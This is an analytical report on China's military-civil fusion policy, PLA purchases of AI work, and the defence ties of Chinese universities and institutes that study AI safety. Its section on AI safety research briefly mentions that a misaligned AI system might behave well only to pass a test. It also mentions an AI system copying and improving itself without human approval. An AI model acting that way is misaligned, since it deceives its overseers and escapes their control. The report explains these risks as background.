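# Joint AI safety research with China and the risk of aiding its military

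## What is military-civil fusion, and why does it matter for AI safety research?

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of integrating its civilian and defence sectors so that each can use the other's technology, people and money. China's leaders pursue it mainly to modernise the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. AI safety research is work on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, whether through accidents, misuse or behaviour that developers did not intend.

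Military-civil fusion matters for AI safety research because American and Chinese researchers do a good deal of AI research together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, report that they collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. Since 2017, China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American papers on AI safety, although Americans still write most of those papers without foreign co-authors. If Chinese universities and companies pass what they learn to the PLA, a joint project meant to make AI safer could also strengthen China's military.

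### From Deng to Xi

The policy has its roots in "civil-military integration", a strategy introduced in 1978 by Deng Xiaoping, who led China after Mao Zedong. At that time, the defense industry mostly helped the civilian economy rather than the other way around. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) explains that Deng encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Mao's policies had devastated the civilian economy, and rebuilding it was the priority, according to The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*. China kept converting military factories into the mid-1990s. By the Five-Year Plan for 2001–05, planners wanted industries that could develop and make both military and civilian products.

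Hu Jintao introduced the present term in 2007, when he told the Communist Party's congress that China should take "a path of military-civilian fusion with Chinese characteristics". *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change of term as a move from combining the military and civilian sectors, with an emphasis on defence technology, to coordinating them in all areas. According to the same analysis, the new term appears four times in the Five-Year Plan for 2011–15 and ten times in the next one.

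Xi Jinping announced in March 2015 that military-civil fusion would become a "national strategy", and the Politburo ratified the decision a year later, according to NDU Press (2019), the publisher of the US National Defense University. In January 2017 Xi set up and chaired a central commission to run it, and the provinces created their own. In a speech that June, reproduced in China Daily's *Deeper Civil-Military Integration* (2017), he presented the strategy as a way to "deal with complex security threats and gain national strategic advantage". The party wrote it into its charter the same year as one of seven national strategies, and China Brief (2025), a Jamestown Foundation publication, describes it as perhaps the most significant of them. The analyst Elsa Kania told a US congressional commission that AI is among the fields where fusion could matter most (Kania (2023), in *The Competitive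 Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*).

Beijing then mostly stopped talking about military-civil fusion. The premier's annual work report had mentioned it every year since 2014, but the South China Morning Post noticed that the 2020 report did not. The Five-Year Plan outlines of March 2021 and March 2026 also omit the term. The Wire China's *China's Military-Civil Defusion* (2024) found that listed companies were obscuring the name of a state fund that invests in makers of dual-use products.

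Most analysts do not think China has retreated from military-civil fusion, and the better evidence supports them. *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2026 article in The Diplomat, points out that the party kept the strategy in its charter when it revised the text in 2022, and that Shandong province's fusion commission was still operating in 2025. A marine laboratory in Qingdao, founded jointly with the PLA Navy's submarine academy, removed "military-civil fusion" from its name but continued the same kind of work. Liza Tobin, Addis Goldman and Katherine Kurata, in a chapter of NBR's *The PLA's Long March toward a World-Class Military* (2025), argue that a grander phrase, the "integrated national strategic system and capabilities", has absorbed the old one. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute, likewise describes the successor as a broader undertaking. The U.S.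 Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) records a July 2024 party meeting that again sought to spur fusion by reforming defence science and industry.

McFaul and colleagues are more cautious, calling the reasons for the term's decline unclear, but they judge that Beijing's goals for the defence sector have stayed the same. The surviving commissions show that the policy is still active, but not how much fusion it achieves. The phrase's absence from a possible partner's website therefore offers little reassurance.

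### Does the policy compel anyone?

American officials have often described fusion as a legal duty. Vice President Mike Pence claimed in 2019 that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military", and Secretary of State Mike Pompeo made a similar claim about researchers a few months later. If they were right, every Chinese partner would have to share its work with the PLA, so vetting partners would be pointless.

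CNAS's *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from another Washington think tank, disputes this. It grants that the party-state doesn't need a law to make a company hand over technology, but argues that in practice the government seems to rely more on incentives than on coercion, and that coercion would not produce the integrated system Xi wants. It describes the fusion drive as a response to weakness in the defence sector, where slow state-owned giants dominated, few private companies took part, and those that tried ran into licensing and secrecy rules. In its assessment, fusion was still mostly an aspiration in 2021.

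That assessment is nearly six years old, and later procurement records show a wider range of firms and universities selling to the PLA. Its main distinction, between a state being able to compel any institution and having enlisted all of them, still seems right to careful readers of the policy. So the risk varies from partner to partner, and it can change after a project has begun.

### The institutions involved

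The PLA's traditional suppliers are large state-owned defence companies. China Electronics Technology Group makes radars and command systems, China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation makes missiles and drones, and China North Industries Group (NORINCO) is another major contractor. China Electronics Technology Group alone has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries, so a partner with an innocuous name may belong to a weapons maker.

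The universities closest to the military are the Seven Sons of National Defense: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All seven are public, answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and invest heavily in defence research.

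McFaul and colleagues call a university "civilian" if it is supervised by the Ministry of Education, a provincial or local government, or another agency outside the security services. People at these universities may still work for the PLA, and some of the universities win military contracts.

### What AI safety researchers do

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the example of testing whether a language model will produce instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Researchers who study robustness examine whether a system keeps behaving as expected when its inputs change, including when an attacker changes them.

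Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that they cannot confirm success from a system's behaviour alone, because a misaligned system might behave well just to pass the test. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs, might help, because honest and deceptive behaviour should come from different internal processes even when the outputs look alike. Not all researchers pursue interpretability for safety. Some want a complete science of neural networks, as *AI Alignment* (2023) notes, and such knowledge has many uses.

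Work on standards puts agreed practice into writing, for instance by defining what counts as an AI incident and who should be told about it. Verification research develops technical ways to check a claim about an AI system or its hardware, such as how much computing power a training run used. Verification differs from evaluation in what the tester learns. Bucknall and colleagues contrast discovering what data a developer trained a model on with confirming the developer's claim that it used a particular dataset. An inspector may need to learn much less to confirm the claim.

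### Working in parallel and working together

"Cooperation" covers activities with very different levels of risk, and Bucknall and colleagues divide it into coordination and collaboration. Coordination means the parties acknowledge shared views or pursue a common goal separately. Their example is the 2024 Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses, without setting up any joint effort. Collaboration means the parties do the work together, as the American and British AI safety institutes did when they ran a joint testing exercise.

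Some projects fall between the two. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, began in 2024 as an effort of 30 countries, including the United States and China (current edition: Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Its contributors write together, but they don't have to open their laboratories or share models to review the literature.

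### How a joint project could end up helping the PLA

Four things have to be true before a joint safety project aids the PLA:

1. Someone who sees the work has a path to the military. This could be the partner, a partner's colleague or student, or a stranger who reads the published paper.
2. The project yields something usable, such as a method, a dataset, a skill or access to computers.
3. The military can absorb it, which takes engineers, equipment and an organisation willing to change what it does.
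4. The military would not have had it anyway. Whatever it gains beyond what it would have obtained without the project is the project's marginal contribution.

If any link fails, the project gives the PLA nothing. The chance of a transfer that matters is the product of four probabilities, each estimated assuming the earlier links hold. If every link had even odds, that chance would be one in sixteen. Nobody has measured the actual probabilities, and the links tend to hold or fail together. For example, a partner in a weapons laboratory supplies both the path and the engineers. The product also leaves out the size of the harm, and even a small chance of a serious military gain may be enough reason not to take part in a project.

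Arguments about particular projects are usually about one of these links. On the second, a shared definition of an AI incident is of little use to a drone designer, but some safety methods also improve a system's general performance, a side effect researchers call a capability externality. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its further training. It can make a model both better behaved and more useful.

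The third link can fail, because procurement problems can keep a good idea from reaching the military in China, as in other countries. In 2021 CNAS described the PLA as largely cut off from the commercial technology sector, and Tobin and her co-authors cite PLA researchers who complain that the military has no standard way of working out what equipment it needs.

Evidence from July 2026 on the last two links is mixed. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems for defence purposes. These researchers can therefore make some use of foreign AI, at least in papers and patents, which are some way short of equipment in the field. They obtained the outputs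 without a research partner, so a joint project would add less if it supplied only what they can already get this way. But their access to model outputs doesn't reduce the risk from a project that would teach them something those outputs don't reveal.

### The cost of staying apart

Refusing to cooperate also carries risks. AI accidents and misuse cross borders, so a country that has secured its own systems is still exposed to everyone else's. Rivals sometimes work together on problems that neither can manage alone. Bucknall and colleagues cite American and Chinese agreements to combat money laundering through cryptocurrency. They also imagine a technique that reliably lowers the risk of an AI system copying and improving itself without human approval. The country that invented it would have a selfish reason to share it with a rival, as long as this revealed no commercial or military secrets.

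Systems for handling such risks are underdeveloped. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and that there were marked gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. The study was itself a collaboration, led by people from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge. They acknowledged that military AI is an important part of the subject but left it out, which is one way to make joint work possible.

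All this supports joint research more strongly for some problems than for others. Coordination may be enough for many cross-border risks, since two governments can warn each other about a dangerous incident without doing research together. The argument for joint research is stronger where both sides have to trust the same tool. For example, a method for checking compliance with an AI agreement is of little value if one side built it alone and the other suspects a hidden flaw.

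## How far does military-civil fusion reach into Chinese firms and universities?

Outsiders can partly check whether a research partner has links to the military, because the PLA publishes many of its requests for bids and names many of the winners. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has used these records in three studies of the AI the PLA buys and the organisations that sell it. These studies are the best public evidence of how far fusion has gone, although they cover only sales to the military.

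Most of the PLA's spending on AI-related work still goes to established defence companies, but hundreds of firms with no declared state ownership and dozens of civilian universities also supply such work.

### How CSET counted the contracts

For the largest of the three studies, published in September 2025, McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. Most announced the winner of a competition, and the rest announced a supplier the buyer had picked without one.

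The researchers first searched procurement records for Chinese keywords such as "neural network" and "swarm". They then checked each project's title against longer lists of AI and non-AI terms, and separately asked an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, whether the notice fitted their definition. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed and had a person decide if they didn't.

The dataset's definition is broad. It covers anything that *may* involve developing or using AI, hardware that may run it, and the collection, processing or labelling of data, but excludes medical systems. The title keywords include "data", "server" and "simulation". A company in the dataset may therefore have sold the PLA a drone or database work rather than a machine-learning model. Chengdu JOUAV Automation, for example, won 12 contracts, mostly for drones and related technology.

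Of the 3,789 organisations that bid, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts as its parent's if the subsidiary named the parent on its website. They sorted the 338 into state-owned companies, which report being owned by the state; research institutions, which are universities and laboratories that no state-owned company oversees; and nontraditional vendors, which are companies that don't report state ownership.

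### Many suppliers, a few big ones

| | Organisations | Contracts won | Total published value | Average value | Contracts with no published value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

*The table covers the 338 organisations with at least two contracts. The first two figures for state-owned companies are worked out from the study's other numbers.*

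Nontraditional vendors won nearly half of these contracts, more than either of the other groups, but received only 26% of the money. State-owned companies received about 63%. Their in-house research institutes won only 121 contracts, but these were worth $132.9 million, more than the contracts of all 243 vendors combined.

The state companies also won more contracts each, averaging about ten compared with about three for the vendors. China Electronics Technology Group won 90. Of the 15 organisations with the most contracts, 11 were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. Only one vendor, the speech-technology company iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

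Traditional defence contractors still receive most of the money, but the PLA also has many civilian suppliers. Following the money is more useful to an analyst who wants to know who equips the PLA. For a foreign researcher wondering whether a particular AI company or university might have the PLA as a customer, the number of suppliers matters more, because two small contracts can be enough for a working relationship with the military.

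Most of the vendors are young and small. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 between 2015 and 2017, when Xi was making fusion a national strategy. Of the 214 firms with less than $10 million in registered capital (the amount that shareholders have committed to invest), all but six are vendors. These figures are equally consistent with the policy bringing new companies into defence work and with a boom in Chinese technology companies that would have happened anyway.

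The label "nontraditional" can also be misleading. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, counts as a nontraditional vendor, but its founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute, where he helped design fighter jets. Two provincial-level governments also invested in the company. Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. The case of iFlytek Digital is less clear, because it belonged to the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives.

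Some of the 764 contracts therefore went to defence insiders with new companies, rather than to civilian AI firms that had decided to work for the military. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Nobody knows how many of the 243 vendors are civilian firms without such ties.

### Universities as suppliers

Almost half of the research institutions' contracts went to the Seven Sons of National Defense, which won 114, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large state research body whose institutes won 92. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33 contracts, the most of any of the Seven Sons, including one worth almost $700,000 to design and verify an algorithm.

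Civilian universities won most of the rest. Some of them study AI safety, and a well-known risk tracker rates some as low risk. McFaul and colleagues say the contracted work has clear military applications and is not basic research. Beijing University of Technology, for instance, won a contract for prototype hardware to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

These contracts are small for a large university. At the average price, one might pay for a few researchers and some equipment. A contract notice names the university but may reveal little about how the winning team relates to the university's other departments. It shows that some part of the university has a path to the PLA, which justifies a closer look at a proposed partner but doesn't justify condemning everyone who works there.

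### What the PLA wants to buy

Award notices identify suppliers but give little detail about the technology. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 requests for proposals, which the PLA issues earlier in the process, from the same two years. They used a language model to translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves and checked the relevant ones against the Chinese.

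They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting. Within those fields, the PLA asked for almost everything. It wanted software to:

- combine data from satellites, drones and other sensors to find and track ships
- pick out submarines from underwater noise
- work out the orbits and likely purposes of satellites
- control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles
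- produce deepfakes, and detect them

Several of these would help offset American strengths, especially under the sea and in space. The PLA also wants AI to help its commanders make decisions, partly because it sees weaknesses in its officers. Other requests were more mundane, such as predicting fog at sea, translating Ukrainian documents and spotting early signs of an epidemic.

None of the PLA's requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many set deadlines of only three to six months. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is running cheap experiments and expects little from each. They were struck by how openly it described sensitive needs, and suggest it did so to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry.

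A military that orders hundreds of small prototypes has more chances to try a new method from a university laboratory than one that buys only through large, slow programmes. The PLA may therefore be better able to absorb what a joint project produced. But the requests are, in the words of the study's title, a wish list. Probasco and colleagues do not know how well the resulting systems performed, or whether the PLA adopted any of them. Outsiders can't easily check their reading, because the requests are no longer online and the study doesn't cite individual documents.

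### Has the reach grown since 2020?

China's defence sector already had a wide base of young suppliers in 2020. In a 2021 study, CSET identified 273 suppliers in 343 AI-related equipment contracts, drawn from more than 66,000 procurement records that PLA units and state defence companies had issued in 2020. Most were private technology companies founded after 2010, although many had received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state. AI made up about 1.9% of the PLA's public contracts between April and November 2020.

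The counts of 343 and 2,857 contracts aren't directly comparable, because the two studies cover periods of different length and CSET collected and classified the records differently. The newer dataset allows a fairer comparison. It contains 1,039 award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 from the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20% (McFaul and colleagues give 16%, which doesn't match their own counts). The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%, to $183.2 million, though one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend.

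US restrictions have not kept up with the number of suppliers. Only 8% of the 273 suppliers in the 2021 study were on US export control or sanctions lists, and the vast majority of the vendors and research institutions in the 2025 study were not under US sanctions either. An organisation's absence from those lists is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't work for the PLA. Washington could respond by restricting everyone, and Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the 2025 study, sees it leaning that way. "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy," he told The Wall Street Journal, in remarks that CSET republished.

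### What the records leave out

The biggest gap is secret procurement. The 2,090 award notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, while China's military spending is several hundred billion dollars a year. In 2021 CSET estimated that the PLA was probably spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI-related systems. If it spent only that much in 2023 and 2024, the priced notices cover about a sixth of its spending on those systems.

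This could bias the results in either direction. The most sensitive work probably goes to established defence companies with the right clearances, in which case the vendors' share is smaller than public notices suggest. But McFaul and colleagues explain that a company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid for non-public ones, so some vendors could be doing much more for the PLA than the notices show.

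Other gaps are easier to describe:

- CSET is missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023.
- More than a quarter of the notices have no price. The problem is worst for research institutions, so their total is probably the most understated.
- The classification relies on what organisations disclose about their own ownership, and Chinese corporate structures are notoriously opaque.
- McFaul and colleagues did not classify the 1,222 winners with only one contract, so nobody knows how many of those are ordinary civilian firms.

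One of the study's more hopeful findings for Beijing rests on thin data. State companies won 63% of their recorded bids, and vendors and research institutions won 61%. McFaul and colleagues take this as a challenge to the notion that state companies face little competition. But each notice lists at most the three most competitive bidders. Lower-placed bidders aren't recorded, so if vendors often finish low, their real success rate is below 61%. The rates would also look alike if state companies mostly competed with each other for large contracts while vendors competed for small ones.

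The records also don't show why a company bid. Selling to the PLA can bring higher margins than selling to civilians, along with subsidies and prestige. Fusion policies may have strengthened those incentives, but McFaul and colleagues say they can't tell whether the policies caused the pattern they found.

### Is the policy working?

Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai made the best-developed sceptical case in a 2021 CNAS paper, calling fusion mostly an aspiration. They cited Chinese experts who estimated in 2019 that only 2% of China's private high-tech companies did any defence work, mainly in supporting roles. That was up from under 1% in 2010, so nearly a decade of effort had achieved very little.

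Kania and Laskai described several obstacles to military-civil fusion. Xi had largely given up on reforming the large state companies. Companies with foreign investors, even from Hong Kong, could not get the licences needed to participate fully, which excluded many of China's leading technology firms. The state had announced more than 35 fusion investment funds worth $68.5 billion in total, but there were signs that some had not spent what they raised, or had raised less than they claimed. A proposed law to promote fusion had stalled at the drafting stage.

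Companies could also be slow to cooperate. When a regulator demanded user data from Didi, the ride-hailing company, Didi eventually handed it over as paper printouts. *China's Military-Civil Fusion and Military Procurement* (2021), an article in the journal Asia Policy, suggests that fusion's record reflects a wider problem with bringing market forces into China's state-owned sector.

How does this look after the newer studies?

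The claim about state companies has held up well. These companies still receive most of the money, and McFaul and colleagues agree that they remain shielded from competition for major weapons systems. Barriers to entry also remain. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read were open only to companies that had operated for at least three years, which excludes start-ups in a field that changes quickly.

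The 2% estimate may well have been right too, but it was never very reassuring, because China has so many technology companies that a tiny share of them can make up most of the PLA's AI suppliers. For the same reason, the 243 vendors don't show that fusion has reached most of the private sector, and the typical Chinese AI company may still do no military work.

Kania and Laskai's description of the PLA as "effectively cordoned off" from the commercial technology economy is now out of date, at least in AI, where the PLA buys from many small firms and asks for bids from more. CSET's contracts from 2020 suggest that the separation was already incomplete when they wrote. Kania and Laskai did expect the number of participants to rise, and in 2023 Kania told the congressional commission that fusion was a "consequential component" of Beijing's strategy for overtaking the United States.

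Other recent assessments vary. Lee (2025), a serving major published by the US Marine Corps University's press, concludes in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy* that fusion has accelerated the PLA's modernisation. Cheung (2025), in *Back to the Future*, is more guarded about National Strategic Integration, fusion's broader successor, which he considers opaque and still in its infancy. An article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks argues that China has made real progress in its weapons but that political patronage still holds back procurement reform.

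Lee's conclusion needs evidence that civilian technology has produced better equipment in the field, which procurement notices can't provide. The notices support the narrower conclusion that the PLA has found many civilian suppliers for small AI projects, while established companies have kept the large contracts.

### Products can arrive without the company

Both the sceptics and CSET mostly count companies that choose to work for the military, which leaves out companies whose technology reaches it without their consent. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, stated in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications to its robots. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks accepts that this is more or less true and considers it the real problem. It says the Communist Party brought the military to Unitree through channels that didn't require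 a direct order, a classified contract or the company's consent.

AI models can reach the PLA this way even more easily than robots can. Probasco and colleagues found PLA units asking contractors to deploy models from DeepSeek, which is based in Zhejiang province. These are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so a contractor doesn't need DeepSeek's help or permission. The award notices may therefore understate the PLA's access to the province's technology. Zhejiang is a centre of Chinese AI, but only five of the 331 suppliers whose headquarters CSET could locate are there.

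A clean procurement record means that the PLA isn't known to be paying an organisation, but the PLA may still use the organisation's products. The PLA can also use models that American companies release openly, so this possibility is not a reason to treat a Chinese partner as a military supplier.

### How different is the United States?

Chinese planners borrowed much of the idea of military-civil fusion from the United States. Kania and Laskai report that Chinese scholars also use the term for the American system, which they regard as the most advanced example. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has worked closely with universities and companies for decades, and the wider partnership between the US government and private industry produced the internet, GPS and stealth technology. China has copied some of these methods by running DARPA-style competitions and setting up a military group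 in Shenzhen to find useful commercial technology, much like the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. CSET's term "nontraditional vendor" also comes from an American report, on how the Pentagon could buy from more companies.

Civilian universities with military contracts are therefore not unique to China. If one defence contract ruled out a research partner, Chinese scientists would have to avoid many of the best American universities and several of the largest technology companies.

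In some ways the American system is more integrated than the Chinese one. The Defense Innovation Unit was set up partly to work with start-ups, whereas many PLA requests exclude them. Large American technology companies compete openly for defence work, as Amazon and Microsoft did for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract. Chinese companies have more reason to be discreet because, as Kania and Laskai point out, visible military ties could damage their business abroad. This makes silence about military work harder to interpret when it comes from a Chinese company than from an American one.

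The more important difference is that an American company can refuse a government demand and take its objection to court or to the press. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, and went on to pursue other defence work. Kania and Laskai thought in 2021 that this legal protection, which lets companies work with the military without fear that the state will take their technology, was the one part of the American model that China could not copy. Their argument depends on American officials continuing to respect the law when a company turns them down.

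Chinese companies and researchers have fewer ways to resist. They can delay, as Didi did, but the party has committees inside technology companies and can tie favourable financing to its goals. If it badly wants something, no independent court is likely to stop it. A Chinese scientist may sincerely promise a foreign colleague that their joint work won't go to the military. The promise offers some assurance, since the state doesn't routinely seize civilian research, but the scientist may be unable to keep it.

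## Do the Chinese institutions that study AI safety also work for the military?

Most of the leading Chinese institutions that study AI safety do some military work, but public records rarely show whether their safety researchers take part. Of six major centres, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation won AI contracts from the PLA in 2023 and 2024. Peking University runs defence laboratories. The US government accuses the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence of developing AI for defence, which the academy disputes. Shanghai AI Laboratory has no documented defence ties.

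### Who studies AI safety in China?

By early 2024, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). Eleven research groups wrote a substantial share of them. The research included making language models "unlearn" information and testing whether people could misuse AI in biology and chemistry.

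Some of this research takes place in ordinary university departments and some in specialised institutes. The government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory mainly exists to support the Chinese AI industry. But it also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for evaluating models that, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, includes tests of truthfulness and resistance to attack. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the laboratory later worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, on a strategy for reducing the risks of advanced models.

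The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, calls itself China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its Chinese name describes a research network rather than a laboratory. Foreigners who want to do technical work with Chinese safety researchers will therefore probably work with a particular university or institute, and they need to know who else it works for.

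### The universities

Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 of the PLA's AI contracts in CSET's data. One, from November 2023, was for research on controlling a neural network that makes decisions. The university has cooperation agreements with state-owned makers of aircraft and warships. Its president promoted the university's work on military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech, according to McFaul and colleagues. Kharon, a company that sells data on business risks, found that a laboratory in the university's school of materials science had researched hypersonic weapons, including parts for anti-ship missiles. At least five of the university's schools hold licences that recognise their "military quality" research and products.

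Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. The software might help the PLA stress-test its targeting systems. Tsinghua also has agreements with two state-owned aerospace and missile companies. The Strategist's *China’s military–civil fusion policy has far-reaching implications for universities* reported earlier that Tsinghua had at least eight defence laboratories, one of which worked on air-to-air missiles. In 2013, China's nuclear weapons programme sponsored 40 Tsinghua doctoral students, who had to work for the programme after they graduated.

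Peking University's best-documented military ties are also nuclear. In 2017 it set up a research centre with the organisation that runs China's nuclear weapons programme, partly to promote military-civil fusion. The profile *Peking University*, by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra, adds that the university has four major defence laboratories and clearance to do secret research. In 2021 the university started a doctoral programme in information science and mechanics with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, designed around the academy's needs. For an AI researcher, the doctoral programme matters more than the nuclear work, because information science is much closer to AI and the programme trains people for a military employer.

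### The research institutes

The Institute of Automation won five contracts, including one to develop algorithms for audio data and another to use AI to distinguish magnetic anomalies, probably for advanced sensors. It also holds patents related to drone clustering and air combat. The institute is easy to confuse with the Shenyang Institute of Automation, a robotics centre that also belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and won four contracts. In June 2022, the US Commerce Department put the Shenyang institute on its Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence.

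The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on the Entity List since 25 March 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) says the academy was added because it had acquired or tried to acquire American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". The notice doesn't identify the models, the chips or a military customer.

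The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) called its inclusion on the US Entity List a "wrong decision without any factual basis", in a statement reproduced in MLex's *China's AI institute BAAI opposes US entity list inclusion* (2025). It described itself as a private non-profit institution. It also said that its research is public and that it takes part in international dialogues on AI safety, according to Cheng's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (2025).

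The academy's description of itself doesn't refute the charge, because a non-profit can work for the military and the PLA can use public research. But the US government hasn't published its evidence. Officials from several departments add organisations to the list by majority vote, and they need only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to American interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The listing is a serious warning, but a safety researcher can't tell from it whether the suspected work involved the whole academy or one team.

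Shanghai AI Laboratory's documented links to the state aren't military. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a government group on AI safety standards, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. One of the group's vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. That police connection might worry a partner whose work could be useful for surveillance, but it isn't evidence that the lab works for the PLA.

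American officials put Peng Cheng Laboratory, another Chinese AI centre, on the Entity List because they thought its work was likely to support military-civil fusion, according to MERICS's *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*. Since officials pay attention to laboratories of this kind, the lack of evidence about Shanghai AI Laboratory is slightly more reassuring. The reassurance is still weak, because the public procurement records have gaps and a scientist at the laboratory may also hold a post at a university with its own military ties.

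### Do the US lists identify the right institutions?

The Pentagon keeps a separate list, under Section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, that affects its research funding. The latest version, published in July 2026, includes 130 institutions. The Pentagon says they engage in activities that make the misuse of US-funded research more likely.

| Institution | Status on US lists |
|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | On the Pentagon's list since 23 July 2026 |
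| Tsinghua University | Only its Center for International Security and Strategy is on the Pentagon's list |
| Peking University | Not on the Pentagon's list |
| Institute of Automation | Not named on the Pentagon's list, though its parent academy is |
| Beijing Academy of AI | On the Entity List since 25 March 2025, but not on the Pentagon's list |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Not on the Pentagon's list |

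These listings don't closely match the evidence of military ties. The Pentagon's list omits Peking University, which has a joint centre with the nuclear weapons programme. It also omits Tsinghua as a whole and includes only one part of it, which studies international security rather than weapons or AI engineering.

It is also unclear which parts of the Chinese Academy of Sciences the list covers. USC's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026), an American university's copy of the list, has an entry for the academy "and select affiliates", followed by ten names that don't include the Institute of Automation. But the University of Illinois has told its researchers that the academy itself is on the list. If so, the entry might cover all its institutes.

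The Pentagon's lists may have gaps because it hasn't finished adding institutions. Its early lists focused on the Seven Sons and other defence institutions, and it began adding civilian universities only in 2025. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that governments tend to start with targets that are easy to justify and then broaden the restrictions. China's Ministry of Commerce instead accuses Washington of "politicizing, weaponizing and instrumentalizing scientific cooperation".

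### Screening with ASPI's tracker

Universities that want more than a government list often use ASPI's China Defence Universities Tracker, a database launched in 2019. ASPI rates institutions as low, medium, high or very high risk, based on how close they are to China's military and security agencies. Its criteria include how many defence laboratories and defence research areas a university has, which agency supervises it, how closely it works with the defence industry, and any known cases of espionage. Analysts sometimes add other factors. Shanghai University's high rating, for instance, partly reflects its links to China's territorial ambitions in the South and East China Seas.

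In September 2025 ASPI added about 20 institutions to its tracker, updated more than 60 profiles and revised its risk ratings (ASPI, *The 2025 expansion*, 2025). A year later it added pages on the Institute of Automation, 15 other institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and eight universities in Hong Kong and Macau. The database now covers more than 200 institutions, although full access requires a subscription. ASPI doesn't give risk ratings to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its institutes, so readers have to judge the Institute of Automation's risk from its profile.

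How well do the ratings identify universities that supply the PLA? McFaul and colleagues compared them with the 51 universities in their data that had won at least two AI contracts:

- ASPI rated 29 of them high or very high risk.
- It rated 14 medium or low risk.
- The other eight were not in the tracker.

A foreign university that rejected only partners rated high or very high would have missed 22 of these 51 suppliers, or 43%. If it had also treated a university's absence from the tracker as a reason to investigate, it would have missed 14, or 27%. ASPI warns that institutions outside the tracker may present risks.

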